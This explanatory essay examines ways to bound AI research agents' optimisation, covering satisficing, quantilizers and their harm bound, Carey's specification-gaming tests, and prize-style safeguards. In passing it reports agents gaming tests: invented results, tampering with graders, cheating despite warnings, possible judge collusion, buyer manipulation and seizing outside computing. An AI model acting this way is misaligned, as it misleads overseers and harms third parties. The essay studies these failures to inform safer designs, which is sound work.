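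Charging the agent for what it uses helps only if the charges cover everything. If success is worth $1 million, four extra percentage points of success are worth $40,000, so an agent that had to pay $100,000 for the additional computing would choose A. But stolen computing costs the agent nothing, so it would choose B unless the company had also put a price on the university's loss.

Bostrom expected some readers to suggest a satisficing rule like this one. According to IEET, he replied that an agent with a 95 per cent bar might still not pick a method that a human would find natural. Danaher was unsure what to make of this, because it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility has to be before one may ignore it. Arbital treats the satisficing broomstick as real progress, because it no longer has an endless series of better plans to pursue. But it could still flood the workshop, because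 the rule doesn't forbid excessive effort, and it could also do damage after one o'clock. Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that the limits have to apply at every level of the system, because an agent that satisfices overall may still contain a component that tries to save as much memory as possible by any means.

Current agents show little sign of endless checking. They more often do too little, like the model that submitted an empty file with invented figures when asked to train a program. A satisficer would accept such a shortcut as readily as honest work if it passed the test. Drexler's hope that training would remove wasteful behaviour doesn't apply to this kind of cheating, which is an efficient way to get the score and which reinforcement learning has tended to increase.

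A threshold also gives an agent that can't reach it no reason to stop. For the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to settle, Epoch's rules set no end point except a limit on cost and time.

### A random choice among the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that limits how far an agent can depart from normal behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from the actions a trusted person might take in the agent's place, with a probability for each. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the person was to take it. If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As *q* gets smaller, it comes closer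 to choosing the best-scoring action the person might ever take.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the highest-scoring plan is a disaster. The person would choose it one time in 1,000, and a maximiser would choose it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it chooses the disaster one time in 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, whereas a maximiser might choose from only the bad ones.

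The same reasoning gives a general bound. A quantilizer squeezes the person's probabilities into a fraction *q* of the options, so it takes any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the person would. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the person takes action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does, and *h*(*a*) the harm the action causes, which is never negative. Then:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) ÷ *q*, so Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

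The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, or ten times at *q* = 0.1. The idea is attractive mainly because the developer doesn't need to know in advance which actions are harmful.

The bound is useful only if ordinary behaviour is nearly harmless, because it allows up to ten times as much harm. It also assumes that somebody can describe ordinary behaviour. *Embedded Agency* asks where such "trusted" distributions come from, and for research agents the answer isn't obvious. No person has worked at an agent's speed, so there is no record of what a sensible person would do in its position.

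The bound also covers only a single choice. If an agent applies the rule separately at each step of a plan, the factors can multiply, so after three steps at *q* = 0.1 the agent may be up to 1,000 times as likely as a person to carry out some harmful sequence. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but then the developer needs to know how likely a person is to choose each complete plan.

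The limit on how often a quantilizer takes an action creates a further difficulty for research prizes, because it also applies to actions that succeed. The rule therefore can't increase the chance of success by more than a factor of 1/*q*. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that successful plans get the highest scores.

| Fraction *q* | Largest increase in expected harm | Chance of success if 1 in 100 ordinary attempts works | Chance of success if 1 in a million works |
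|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | None | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 10% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 100% | 0.01% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 times | 100% | 100% |

A quantilizer can be safe and useful on a problem that people sometimes solve. An inducement prize is offered for something nobody has achieved, so ordinary attempts may almost never work. A quantilizer would need a very small *q* to have a good chance of winning, and the bound would then allow an enormous increase in harm.

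Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives a better guarantee than copying people or maximising the score when there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. This is the case when the score leaves out only possible harms. If the limit is instead on how much worse an action can be than its score, either copying people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only copying people has any guarantee.

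Carey also tried the rule on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In the first, the goal was to drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line, but the score measured only how far to the right the car was. An agent that maximised the score drove up the right-hand hill and stayed there. In the second, a robot that scored points for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

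The quantilizers, which had learned from 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task, did better on the true measure than the maximisers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in the car task and in pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's abstract therefore overstates the results when it claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

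### Other ways of trying less hard

Developers have been slow to adopt the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts the intuition that an agent has to search harder to find a reward hack than to find the intended solution. But it expects weaker optimisation to reduce performance too much, because the agent would plan and act less well at everything. The table supports this for difficult research, though less so for routine work. Proponents of a different approach at the research organisation Forethought, who would rather make AI systems averse to risk, also describe how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. For a risk-averse system, each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last. It would prefer a certain $1 million to a 1 per cent chance of $1 billion, and so would have less reason to gamble on seizing power. Risk aversion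 does less to rule out plan B, because breaking into a badly protected computer may not be much of a gamble.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends to quantilizers a theoretical argument that many decision rules, for most goals they could be given, favour options that leave the agent with more power. This is compatible with Taylor's bound, which only compares the quantilizer with the person it learned from. If that person often gathers resources before starting work, the quantilizer will too.

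Another group of researchers proposes agents that don't maximise a score. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues for this approach in general, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) deals with agents that aim for set levels of several quantities at once. Having several targets is important because an agent can sometimes meet a single target with a plan the target was meant to exclude. Suppose the company in the battery example asks for an average chance of success of exactly 0.95. Plan A meets this target and plan B exceeds it, but an agent could also follow plan B 96 per cent of the time and do nothing otherwise, which gives the same average. A second target for the amount of computing would rule this out, as long as the agent counted the university's computers.

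The DeepMind report gives a more favorable assessment of shortening the agent's planning horizon. It describes work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewards the first step for the success of the second, so the agent learns to write tests that are easy to pass. Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, and the agent didn't learn to write easy tests. This works if the overseer can judge a step without waiting to see how it turns out. An overseer can reasonably do that for software tests, but it is much harder for a research idea, since good ideas often look odd until they work.

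### What rivals change

A finite target can stop an agent only if reaching it is enough. Reaching it is never enough in a ranked contest, because a rival's entry may be better. Anthropic's agents had no score at which to stop in the alignment experiment, and some of them resubmitted unchanged methods to try to get a higher score by luck. With a threshold, an agent that had already passed would have had no reason to resubmit, although one just below the threshold would have had a strong reason.

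A race to a threshold has an end point, but it rewards speed. Suppose plan A for the battery material takes ten days, plan B takes six, and a rival's agent will probably finish in eight. Both plans reach the target, but plan A would probably lose. A company that wants a 0.9 chance of winning has therefore ruled out plan A, the honest plan, without changing the target. If the agent stops for three days to ask for permission, plan B takes nine days, so the agent would probably lose by doing what a careful company would want.

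A company that runs all the competing agents can avoid this by fixing a deadline and giving equal credit to every agent that reaches the level by then, as in the shared prizes that Halac and colleagues studied. Rival companies can't easily arrange the same thing among themselves.

Drexler worried less about competition, which he thought would push people to hand over fast, tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, but not strategic ones. A system good enough to make excellent strategic decisions could instead suggest excellent options, and people would have time to choose among them. This is plausible for the choice of what to study, but less so for the choices an agent makes along the way, because these can come too quickly for people to weigh each one. Anthropic's agents tried a method roughly every 20 minutes, day and night.

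*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no interest in systems that are safe because they are limited, and links this to a race to build general AI. Outsiders can't easily check what the three companies want. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects weaker optimisation because it reduces performance, and a company with close rivals has more reason than most to avoid that reduction.

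### Who writes the next target

When an agent meets its target, somebody has to set another, as the CASP organisers do after each round. A series of limited targets can continue indefinitely, so whoever sets them does the open-ended part of the research.

Drexler distinguished three ways for people to be involved. They can participate in the research, which may slow it down. They can guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it by watching what the systems do and intervening when something looks dangerous. He thought people could guide and monitor the research from outside the cycle of experiments without delaying it.

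In the comments on Arbital, a critic of Yudkowsky, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that people could keep up with a system that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, and thought the work would soon become impractical. Suppose a person takes one hour to write and check a target, and an agent takes 24 hours to meet it. Someone who works eight hours a day can keep eight agents busy. A company with 1,000 agents would need 125 such people, or 1,250 if the agents became ten times faster.

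Christiano suggested that the system predict what a person would tell it to do and check with a real person only occasionally. He expected its mistakes to be mostly harmless, since even a rough model of people would predict that they don't want to die. Yudkowsky replied that a system that searches hard for proposals people would approve may find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. The disagreement is partly about how hard the system searches, which is the problem quantilizers were meant to solve.

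An agent that writes targets for other agents needs a goal of its own. If that goal is progress in battery research, it has no natural end. If the company instead rewards the agent for the number of targets the others meet, the agent can do well by writing easy ones.

Expectations of what AI research agents will do have changed quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, discussing Drexler's ideas, predicted that human researchers would still apply the insights of AI research services and build something new with them. It said automating all of AI research might be possible but "wouldn't be anybody's first choice". Anthropic's agents have since done much of that work without human help, although people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. In the open-ended experiment, agents chose poor research directions, which is a practical reason to leave that choice to people for now.

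People who keep the choice of target can also misuse it, which Arbital calls a moral hazard. An agent that does only what its users ask, and then stops, does not protect against users who ask for something harmful.

### Which prize safeguards carry over

Of the limits on prize contestants, budgets carry over best to AI agents. Contestants spend their own money, so their investors decide when to stop. Similarly, a company that runs an agent pays for its computing and can cut it off. But the company has to enforce the limit itself, because an agent can ignore an instruction to spend no more than $300. A spending cap also doesn't limit the damage an agent can do, since a few dollars' worth of computing might be enough to break into a poorly protected system.

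**Staged payment** also works well for AI agents. The Board of Longitude paid Harrison in instalments after he showed it working clocks. A company can likewise release computing power and access to outside systems in stages, after a person approves each one. In the battery example, the agent would have to explain why it needed more computers before it got them. These approvals take human time, which is already in short supply for writing targets.

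Blind tests need stronger protection when the competitors are AI agents than when they are people. A team competing for the Netflix Prize could try to guess the hidden ratings, but was unlikely to break into the company's servers to read them. An agent may try to read the answers or tamper with the grading program, so organisers have to keep both beyond its reach, as Epoch does with its proof checker. Measures like these prevented most of the cheating in Thaman's experiment. However, a blind test protects the score but not third parties. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, harmed a company that had not set the test.

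An AI system used as an independent judge might collude with the agent it is checking. Drexler thought this would be easy to prevent by using many judges with different designs, information and roles, because any one of them could expose a deception. Suppose each of five judges catches 80 per cent of cheating. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five miss only 0.03 per cent of it (0.2⁵), but if they make the same mistakes, they still miss 20 per cent. Companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same public text, so the true figure is probably in between. In Anthropic's experiment the monitor was the same model as the agents, an arrangement Drexler advised against.

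A company could judge an agent's work by whether customers buy the result, much as the pneumonia scheme relied on health ministries to turn down a poor vaccine. But if sales become the agent's reward, the agent has a reason to manipulate the buyer. For AI systems that give advice, Drexler proposes rewarding the quality of the result on the assumption that the client accepts the advice. Suppose one design is worth 100 if a client adopts it but has a 50 per cent chance of adoption, and another is worth 80 and has a 90 per cent chance. An agent rewarded for actual results prefers the second (72 against 50) and also gains by talking the client into it. Under Drexler's rule, the agent offers the first and gains nothing from persuasion. People can still use sales to decide whether to keep using the agent.

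Prize organisers also benefit from having many entrants, since one of them may have an unusually good idea. With agents, each additional attempt is also another chance of harm. If an agent, like the quantilizer in the example, has a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster, then 100 independent copies have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A safety test on a single agent would be quite likely to miss the problem, and a developer who wants to limit the total risk has to consider the number of runs as well as the risk of each.

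Human competitors also have reputations to protect and legal penalties to fear. Baidu apologised after ImageNet's organisers barred its team, but an agent that shuts down after finishing its task has no career to lose. Threats can still affect an agent's behaviour. A warning of disqualification made o3 cheat less, though still far too often for work that matters. The company running the agent can lose both money and its reputation, so organisers should direct penalties at the company if they want them to work.
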